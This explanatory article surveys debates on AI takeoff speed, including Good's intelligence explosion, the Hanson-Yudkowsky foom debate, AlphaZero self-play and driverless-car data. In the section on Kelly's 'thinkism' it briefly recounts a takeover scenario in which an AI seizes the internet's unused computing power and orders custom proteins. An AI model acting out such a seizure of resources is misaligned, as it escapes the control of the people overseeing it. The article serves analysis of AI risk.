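# AI takeoff speed and learning from real-world use

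## What takeoff speed means and why learning in the world might slow it

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, in what AI systems can do or in their effect on the world. It is separate from timelines, which concern when AI reaches human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the categories: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Usage has since changed. In CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, a slow takeoff means months or years, so two people with the same forecast may use different names for it.

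Takeoff may take longer if AI has to learn on the job. Embedded learning means learning by doing real tasks in the setting where they matter, with feedback from that setting. For example, an AI might keep a firm's actual accounts and find out which entries the auditor rejects. If the most useful skills require this, there will be a delay, called the deployment interval, between when a capability first exists in a laboratory and when it is used effectively outside. The opposing view is that more computing power, simulated practice and AI-run research can replace most of this experience. A developer could then get very far before the rest of the world was much involved.

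AI progress can be free of abrupt jumps and still very fast. An abrupt jump is a gain well ahead of what the earlier trend on the same measure would predict, so CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but the slope is very steep. The post discusses Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), which gives about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, even assuming continuous progress.

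Davidson also separated capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Davidson's central guess was that about three years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson expected actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, if developers had aligned the AI with human intentions. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, and Davidson expected workers and organisations facing replacement to resist and people to hesitate to hand over decisions. Davidson thought these obstacles would be much weaker inside AI research, where developers have a strong incentive to use their own systems early.

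### How a current model is trained

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers pass billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute-driven scaling means improving AI mainly by using more computing power, in pre-training or in later stages.

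Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. An artificial task with automatic scoring is called an RL environment. Such a task is replayable, meaning that developers can reset it and have a model attempt it thousands of times in parallel, which they can't do with a negotiation with an actual customer.

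The developer then deploys the model, either inside the company (internal deployment) or outside it, and its weights mostly stay fixed. The model can adapt to the material in a session (in-context learning), but an ordinary conversation does not change the weights. Developers do train released models further, which incorporates some experience from use. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, includes user data from feedback and bug reports, and data that users explicitly allowed the company to train on, alongside internet text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. A new employee, by comparison, still has on Tuesday what they learned on Monday. Lasting improvement of this kind, without loss of earlier skills, is called continual learning, and researchers are trying several methods to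 achieve it.

A learner's sample efficiency and transfer also matter here. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice it needs to acquire a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, as the AI news publication Transformer notes in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, while the robotaxi company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more driving to train its cars. Transfer is how much a skill or way of learning gained in one domain helps in another.

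### Two expectations about what happens next

Both positions appear in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, holds that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. An agent that books travel or drives a car runs into odd cases that nobody anticipated. It can learn to handle them, but often only by working within real organisations, where data accumulates slowly and people may not want to be experimented on. Tom Reed goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on, and that for most kinds of work these come only from slow, expensive interaction with the world.

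Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks companies might avoid most of this through transfer. After ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only ten thousand real examples of long legal or engineering work instead of ten million. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out a fuller sequence, in which scaling continues until AI matches human AI researchers and a software intelligence explosion follows. In such an explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Whether progress would actually accelerate depends on a returns parameter, r, which relates research effort to gains in efficiency. During this period, AI would develop a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a human, then apply it to the rest of the economy.

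This disagreement leads fairly directly to another about whether progress will come in jumps. If every field needs its own round of deployment and data collection, gains should arrive in many small steps. Reed already sees this in how RL environments are built, where one supplier says an engineer spends a week fixing a single observed failure in a model. On the other view, progress could be smooth inside a lab but still cause sudden change outside it, because outsiders would encounter only the finished system. Cotra suspects that the current unevenness of AI skills might disappear all at once, since companies are trying to build a truly general system.

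Both sides expect AI to learn coding and AI research early, because code is easy to check and AI laboratories already employ the experts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the full automation of coding as one milestone and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, as another. The two sides disagree about how soon other work follows. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Reed expects AI to learn fields one at a time, as it is used in each for long enough to supply the data, and suggests that laboratories may run whole industries themselves to get that data. Transformer describes the disagreement as one between months and perhaps five years, twenty years or longer.

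That difference determines how much warning the public gets. Narayanan expects economic change to take decades and weaker systems to spread first, so that defences can develop alongside them. Cotra worries that companies will use their AI almost entirely for research and earn just enough from products to keep investors interested, so that the large effects on everyone else come only at the end. People who knew only chatbots would then face a far more flexible system with little preparation.

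Neither had decisive evidence in April 2025. Cotra pointed out that transfer is hard to measure because outsiders do not know what went into a model's training, so they cannot tell a new skill from one it was trained on. Narayanan named two results that would count against the speed limit. The first was any real-world capability developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a sound legal complaint after talking to the client. The second was a general personal assistant that worked out of the box, booking flights and sending emails well enough that people wanted it.

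### Three different jobs for real-world exposure

Arguments about deployment often treat as one three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that AI has to go through a period of real-world use before it is useful, the second is that this use provides data that makes AI more capable, and the third is that it gives society a chance to see what is coming.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck because a system that cannot learn on the job is hard to employ the way one employs a person. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replied that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level, with no continual learning, would still transform a great deal because people would build their work around what the models could do. Usefulness also depends on how much harm mistakes do. Narayanan found research assistants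 more useful than shopping agents, since a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. A hospital might require a year of supervised trials before it trusted a diagnostic system, which would delay adoption even if the system became no more capable during that year.

The claim that exposure raises capability is stronger, and it is the one that could imply slower AI progress. Reed complains that people on both sides treat the spread of AI through the economy as something that follows capability, when much capability may come from it. But internal deployment is embedded learning too, so the public need not be involved. Forethought points out that AI companies have unrestricted access to one real workplace, their own, and can study every failure of an AI system at AI research in the setting where it occurred. Even if Reed is right that practice needs real problems, a company could have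 plenty of them in AI research. The open question would then be how far the resulting skill extends to other work.

A developer can learn from a model's use without the public getting any warning, as when a company tests the model only on its own staff. A model can also be used publicly at thousands of firms while its developer learns little from it, because, as Forethought observes, developers win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Warning also depends on people looking for dangers. When Cotra asked what would happen if the first proper trial found that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox, Narayanan answered that testing should begin early enough to show the danger approaching. Narayanan also agreed that seeing AI systems take over procurement or lead teams inside companies would be strong evidence that AI was on a faster course.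 Disclosing such internal use could warn the public even if the systems were never released.

### What faster computing can and cannot shorten

The time needed for real-world feedback can limit the gains from faster computing. As a hypothetical example, suppose each cycle of improvement takes 90 days of computing to train and test a new model, then 30 days of real-world use to find out what is wrong with it, for a total of 120 days. If computing became ten times faster, it would take 9 days, but the feedback would still take 30. The cycle would then take 39 days, making it roughly three times faster.

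In general, if computing becomes *s* times faster, the cycle lasts 90/*s* + 30 days and the gain is 120 divided by that sum.

| Computing speed | Days per cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 120 | 1× |
| 2× | 75 | 1.6× |
| 10× | 39 | 3.1× |
| 100× | 30.9 | 3.9× |
| No limit | approaches 30 | approaches 4× |

However large *s* becomes, the gain cannot exceed fourfold, because the 30 days remain. This is Amdahl's law in computer engineering. *Superintelligence 6* records that the writer Kevin Kelly made the same objection to Bostrom's fast takeoff, arguing that faster thought does little for progress once it has to wait on slower processes.

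The ceiling depends on assumptions that the two sides dispute. The example assumes that every cycle needs its own month of feedback. If simulation were good enough that a developer had to check against the world only once in ten cycles, ten cycles would take 90 days of the faster computing plus one month of use, or 12 days per cycle, which restores the full tenfold gain. A developer might also start training the next model before all the reports on the last one were in. The ceiling also does not limit how much a model improves in each cycle, and a better learner might learn more from the same month. But the ceiling could also be lower than in the example. If feedback took 90 days, faster computing could at most double the pace.

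It also matters whether the 30 days are needed to collect enough experience or to wait for results. The volume of experience grows with the number of people or AI copies gathering it. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras. In four months they would supply about 300 years of experience, and 10,000 people would supply the same amount in 12 days. If AI companies lack volume, they can shorten the wait by paying more willing participants or deploying many copies of a model.

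Running more copies of an AI system does not make a slow result arrive sooner. A thousand systems can run a thousand trials of a drug at once, but Transformer notes that finding out whether the drug slows ageing may take 60 years. Both camps mostly accept delays of this sort. Delays also add up when each attempt depends on the outcome of the one before. In Reed's example, every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains the job aloud. Reed suspects that training would first need months of these recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Ten times as many cameras would not remove the need for repeated attempts, though a more sample-efficient learner might need fewer of them.

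Some skills also provide few examples to learn from. When a role is so specialized that only one person does it, Forethought expects AI to learn by shadowing that person, as an apprentice would, and accepts that this will be slower.

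## 1948 to 2014: Can a machine become capable by thinking alone?

In a 1948 report to Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing considered letting a machine learn from the world. He imagined replacing every part of a person with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, at some danger to the public. Turing thought this was probably the surest way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. The alternative was to start with a brain that had little or no body and give it work that needs little contact with the outside world, such as chess, code-breaking or mathematics. Turing thought learning languages would be the most impressive achievement, but doubted it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.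 Language models have since proved him wrong by learning languages mostly from text.

### Turing's child machine and Good's intelligence explosion

In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing asked how such a machine would get its knowledge. He estimated that writing the whole program by hand might take sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, which he guessed would take about as much work as educating a human child. Experimenters would test how well one child machine learned, then try another. Turing expected this to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it. He thought the machine would not need legs, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He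 did not know whether to start with something abstract like chess or to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English, so he recommended trying both.

Turing also noticed a limit on learning from reward. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A model that works for hours and gets a single score similarly receives little information. Turing's remedy was to give the machine instructions in a language as well.

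Elsewhere in the paper, Turing compared minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, but a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, but did not claim to have a convincing argument that it could.

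In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

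Good's argument doesn't imply any particular speed of progress. Each machine might be harder to design than the one before, so progress could slow even as the designers improved. Good also treated design as purely intellectual work, leaving out the time needed to build and test each machine or to collect missing knowledge.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2011

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated this question. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky called this going "foom". Hanson also expected fast change. Extrapolating from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, Hanson thought the economy might double about once a month after the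 next transition. But Hanson expected the growth to spread across many firms that traded with and copied one another, so the debate was largely about where fast growth would happen.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help their makers build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

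Hanson then applied this to AI. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat had built EURISKO, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program. Lenat concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. For his next project, Cyc, people entered common-sense knowledge by hand so that the system would eventually know enough to read and ask questions on its own. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible. If knowledge matters more than design, a clever new design is less likely to set off an intelligence explosion.

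Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people search efficiently among possible ideas. If a system could derive specific facts from general principles, people would not need to enter so many facts. His main argument, though, was that an AI that could rewrite its own source code would differ from earlier sources of progress, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next one. Cats do not redesign the evolutionary process that produced them. Scientists build on earlier science using brains of the same design as the first farmers had, and Engelbart's tools also left their users' brains unchanged.

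Yudkowsky illustrated this with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. With *x* for ability, growth changes from d*x*/d*t* = *c* to d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and ability then doubles every 0.69/*k* units of time. Doubling could take an hour or ten years, depending on *k*, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky expected a weak AI to make almost no progress, since it would be no better at redesigning itself than a chimpanzee would be at redesigning its brain. Above some threshold of ability, he expected an AI to improve itself very rapidly, which he called going "foom".

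One objection was that each gain might require exponentially more rewriting. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors and had not seemed to need exponentially more time for each increase in intelligence. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence about engineers trying to go beyond human level, because it comes from evolution and covers brains only up to that level.

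Hanson replied that an AI able to change its own design might not know how to change it well. Hanson also took Yudkowsky's theory to predict that growth had sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. But of the five main events in one account of the fossil record, Hanson could match perhaps two to changes like cells and sex, and none to the largest kind. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans had raised them much more than the other two. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that no past event was similar enough to a self-improving AI for this kind of extrapolation.

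They also disagreed about whether one project could keep a lead. Hanson observed that the winners in farming and industry had gained a less lopsided advantage than those in earlier transitions, and thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky thought AI research contained "upward cliffs", where one discovery could put a project far ahead even if everyone had shared everything up to that day.

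Hanson would have been more impressed by a precedent, such as a small team gaining sudden power from tools that improved one another, but could not recall one. He also predicted that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import the knowledge in Cyc. He expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use random human writing. One reader did not take this for granted, and another asked whether this meant an AI that skipped Cyc and went straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. Language models came much closer to this, but they needed enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson.

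Yudkowsky looked for evidence in attempts at self-improvement that had stalled. EURISKO stopped improving, and an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, does not keep getting faster when someone runs it repeatedly on its own code. A good theory had to explain why these failed while human brains transformed the world. Evidence that each gain was exponentially harder to achieve than the last would have counted against foom. Years of slow AI progress would not have counted against it, because Yudkowsky expected little progress below the threshold. This made his theory hard to test in advance.

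In 2011 they debated in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, whether the first groups to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson later wrote that the key issue was how big the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. A single team could pull ahead by finding one of a few very powerful insights, but if there are many small ones, a large economy will probably find most of them first.

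### Experiments that take calendar time

In September 2008, a few weeks before the main debate, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a different difficulty in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He was responding to a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves protein folding, orders custom proteins by email and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would need a particle collider. Simulations can run fast, but researchers have to check them against real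 cells, which takes longer. Kelly still hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly. The economist Bryan Caplan likewise argued on Econlib (2013) that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that better thinkers need less data. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells, and the Romans had the technology for hot-air balloons but apparently never thought of them. A superior intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. It could also run smaller and faster experiments, and more of them at once. One robotic system already tested 1,536 compounds simultaneously.

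The reply gives no evidence for the ratio of ten to a thousand, and the time saved would depend on whether the experiments must run one after another. If each takes a year and depends on the result of the previous one, doing ten instead of a thousand saves 990 years. If they can all run at the same time, doing fewer saves no time, because either number takes one year. Even according to the reply, models of the world need physical tests.

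Protein folding later provided mixed evidence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods, and each prediction took far less time than an experiment. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

### Stored knowledge and spare hardware

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of an intelligence explosion as a fraction:

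rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, that effort grows as the AI becomes more capable. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's ability grows exponentially, as in the wheelbarrow example. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and the AI improves at a steady rate.

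One of Bostrom's two reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low around human level was stored human knowledge. Suppose a system can read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a computer. It thinks quickly but knows little, so its overall ability might be about human level. Within a few weeks, it could read the Library of Congress and know far more than any person. Its ability would rise very quickly even if nobody improved its design.

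This argument uses something like Hanson's view of knowledge to reach something like Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ability depends on a large stock of knowledge that people have already written down, a machine that learns to read can acquire that knowledge quickly. The argument does not work for skills that nobody has written down, or for the results of experiments that nobody has done. It also requires an AI to reach roughly human level before it has absorbed most of what people have written. But developers trained language models on huge amounts of text from the start, and much of the gain from reading therefore came before human level.

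Bostrom's other reason was spare hardware, or "hardware overhang". If software is the last obstacle, developers may already have far more computing power than one human-level system needs. As soon as the software worked, they could then run thousands of copies, or run one copy much faster. If the first human-level system needed nearly all the available chips, there would be no such jump, and further growth would require more chips or more efficient software.

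### What nobody could test by 2014

In 2014 researchers had no general-purpose learner to test these ideas on. Programs such as IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz in 2011, could extract facts from text, but with little understanding. To find out whether knowledge or design matters more, researchers would have needed to train one capable system on different amounts of material, and different systems on the same material. People argued about this again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games.

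Researchers also lacked a good measure of how much harder AI improvements become to find as the easier ones run out. Without it, Bostrom's fraction is compatible with either an explosion or steady growth. They couldn't settle Kelly's dispute with *Think Twice* either, because that would require an AI able to choose its own scientific experiments, and a comparison of how many experiments it and human scientists needed for the same problem.

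## Games and driving: where practice could be simulated and where it could not, 2009 to 2026

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that a program could reach superhuman strength at Go, and then at chess, by practising only against itself. Google's driverless-car project, by then a company called Waymo, had started in 2009 but did not offer the public driverless rides until 2020. Both relied on neural networks and simulated practice, so comparing them helps show when simulation can replace real-world experience.

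### How self-play works

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used it to train AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and had no human games to copy. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*. Training repeats a cycle:

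1. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
2. A search tries out promising continuations, 1,600 for each move, using the network to judge the positions it reaches. This produces new move probabilities, *π*, which are usually better than the network's own.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides according to *π* until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
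4. The training process adjusts the network's weights, *θ*, to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*. The improved network guides the next search.

The adjustment reduces a single number:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search ranked highly. The third discourages very large weights, and *c* sets how strongly.

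A game of Go has only one result, and Turing worried about feedback this sparse, but the search also supplies a training target for every move. The search can do this because the program knows the rules exactly and can try out moves without playing them.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called this version AlphaZero.

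| | AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaZero, Go | AlphaZero, chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the whole run | 4.9 million | 21 million | 44 million |
| Length of the run | 3 days | 34 hours | 9 hours |
| Earlier program it overtook | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Lee | Stockfish |
| Time needed to overtake it | 36 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after several months of training that began with human games. AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It needed a larger network and a 40-day training run of 29 million games to beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger DeepMind program that used human data, by 89 games to 11. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none.

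The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on a single chip. If the games came at a steady rate, AlphaZero had played about 19 million games of chess when it overtook Stockfish. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero also reached AlphaGo Lee's level in less than a quarter of the time AlphaGo Zero took, but probably played about twice as many games. These systems needed many games to learn, but this mattered little because simulated games were so easy to generate.

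Copying human play worked less well than self-play. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson had emphasised accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero ignored centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected progress to depend on components from many firms, but AlphaGo Zero was a fairly simple system from one laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any AI redesigning itself.

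Hanson replied that the question was whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world at tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. He noted that programmers already had simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, but still solved most problems with complicated combinations of tools, so he considered one more simple tool little evidence either way. In an earlier exchange about Go on the blog Overcoming Bias, he had argued that most innovation comes from detailed practice rather than targeted research.

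AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human strategy when it has exact rules. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine can do in a world whose rules it must first discover. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine what position each move would lead to, when the game was over and who had won. Later systems such as EfficientZero had to learn how their games worked, but they could still practice on them with few resources. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go was a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He suggested that Hanson's side might now fall back on the idea that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks extremely fast. Yudkowsky wanted people to write down this assumption, which is close to the modern case for embedded learning, and watch for evidence against it.

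AlphaZero's learning method worked for three different games, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could master them all. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and what one network learned about chess did not help another play Go. Single language models have since learned a very wide range of skills, which counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need complicated combinations of tools. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, these models depended on human knowledge.

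According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly throughout training. Go players outside DeepMind saw only the finished program, so its progress may have looked to them like an abrupt jump.

### Driverless cars from 2009 to 2026

Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads took ten years and the next 10 million took about one, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Nearly all of those miles had a person in the car who could take over. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in suburban Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo (2023) reported its first million "rider-only" miles (without a human driver) early in 2023. The total passed 100 million in mid-2025 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data.

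In September 2026, Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271.3 million miles, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, and its human figures come from police reports, leave out freeways and include an estimate for unreported injury crashes. These choices could change the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large.

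Waymo's injury crash rate relative to human drivers has barely changed as its cars have driven more miles. Over the first 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for people, a reduction of 85%. The early and later reductions are only roughly comparable because the methods and mix of cities differ, but by this measure, 38 times as much driving did not make the cars much safer relative to people. The added driving mostly came with service in more places and to many more passengers.

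Tesla trains its driving system largely on camera video from cars that customers drive or supervise, so it gathers experience from their trips before sending out cars without drivers. Waymo, by contrast, runs its own fleet, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several kinds of sensor indispensable.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 and started carrying passengers without a safety monitor early in 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%*, 2026). In July, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026), and in early September it announced a million (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026).

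In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari found it unclear whether this included supervised driving, but most of it was probably unsupervised. Tesla's best driverless week by mid-October was 558,000 miles, or about 80,000 a day, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). By December the fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day, which 凤凰网 describes as nearly three times its pace six weeks earlier. That earlier pace matches Lambert's figure if both count driverless miles. Waymo was still well ahead, averaging 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter.

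Tesla's AI chief said the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had no notable incidents. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 per 380,000 miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The record Tesla describes could therefore come from a very safe system or from one no safer than a human driver.

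### Why simulation was not enough for driving

Waymo also practises in simulation. *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a personal web page and a weak source, reports more than 20 billion simulated miles by February 2026, about a hundred for every real driverless mile. The podcast Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) describes a single model that powers the driver, the simulator and a critic that judges the driving. These correspond to AlphaZero's player, rules and final score, except that Waymo has to learn all three. If the model is wrong about how cyclists behave, for example, its simulated cyclists might behave wrongly too, and the critic might rate a dangerous manoeuvre as acceptable. Waymo has to check for such errors against the behaviour of real cyclists.

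Go and driving differ on four features that make practice easy:

| Feature | Go and chess | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | The rules define every position | Engineers must approximate people, weather and sensors |
| Cheap failure | A lost game costs a little computing | Simulated crashes are cheap, but real ones can kill |
| Fast feedback | A training game lasts seconds or minutes | Small mistakes show up at once, but serious crashes are millions of miles apart |
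| Clear score | Win, draw or loss | A crash is clear, but a good driver must also be lawful, predictable and not too slow |

The lack of an exact simulator makes the other problems worse. A developer could use one to create rare situations at any time, and failures in it would hurt nobody. Because developers don't have one, the car has to encounter some of those situations on the road. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that AI in the physical world has no way to reload after a mistake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

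Rare events also make it slow to show that a car is safe. If crashes happen at random at a rate of *λ* per million miles, the chance of seeing none in *n* million miles is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.21 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles. A developer would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to be fairly confident that its cars did better than people. At Waymo's early pace of about a million miles a year, this would have taken 14 years. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, it would take less than four weeks.

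The same calculation gives about 800,000 miles for all injury crashes, which are more common. A developer can therefore get some reassurance fairly early from data on minor crashes and near misses, then expand its fleet as the evidence improves. It has to expand gradually, because a fleet big enough to provide data on serious crashes quickly could also cause many of them.

A company can also lose years of work because of a single crash. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

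Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison of driving with AlphaZero, in which safety limits how quickly each round of learning can go, so learning to drive takes decades rather than hours. The difference is real but overstated, because the comparison sets the hours of one AlphaZero training run against the years of Waymo's whole project, including research, car design and setting up a business. DeepMind's work on Go also took years. It would be fairer to compare the time needed for one round of improvement, but outsiders do not have that figure for driving.

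### Learning, permission and business

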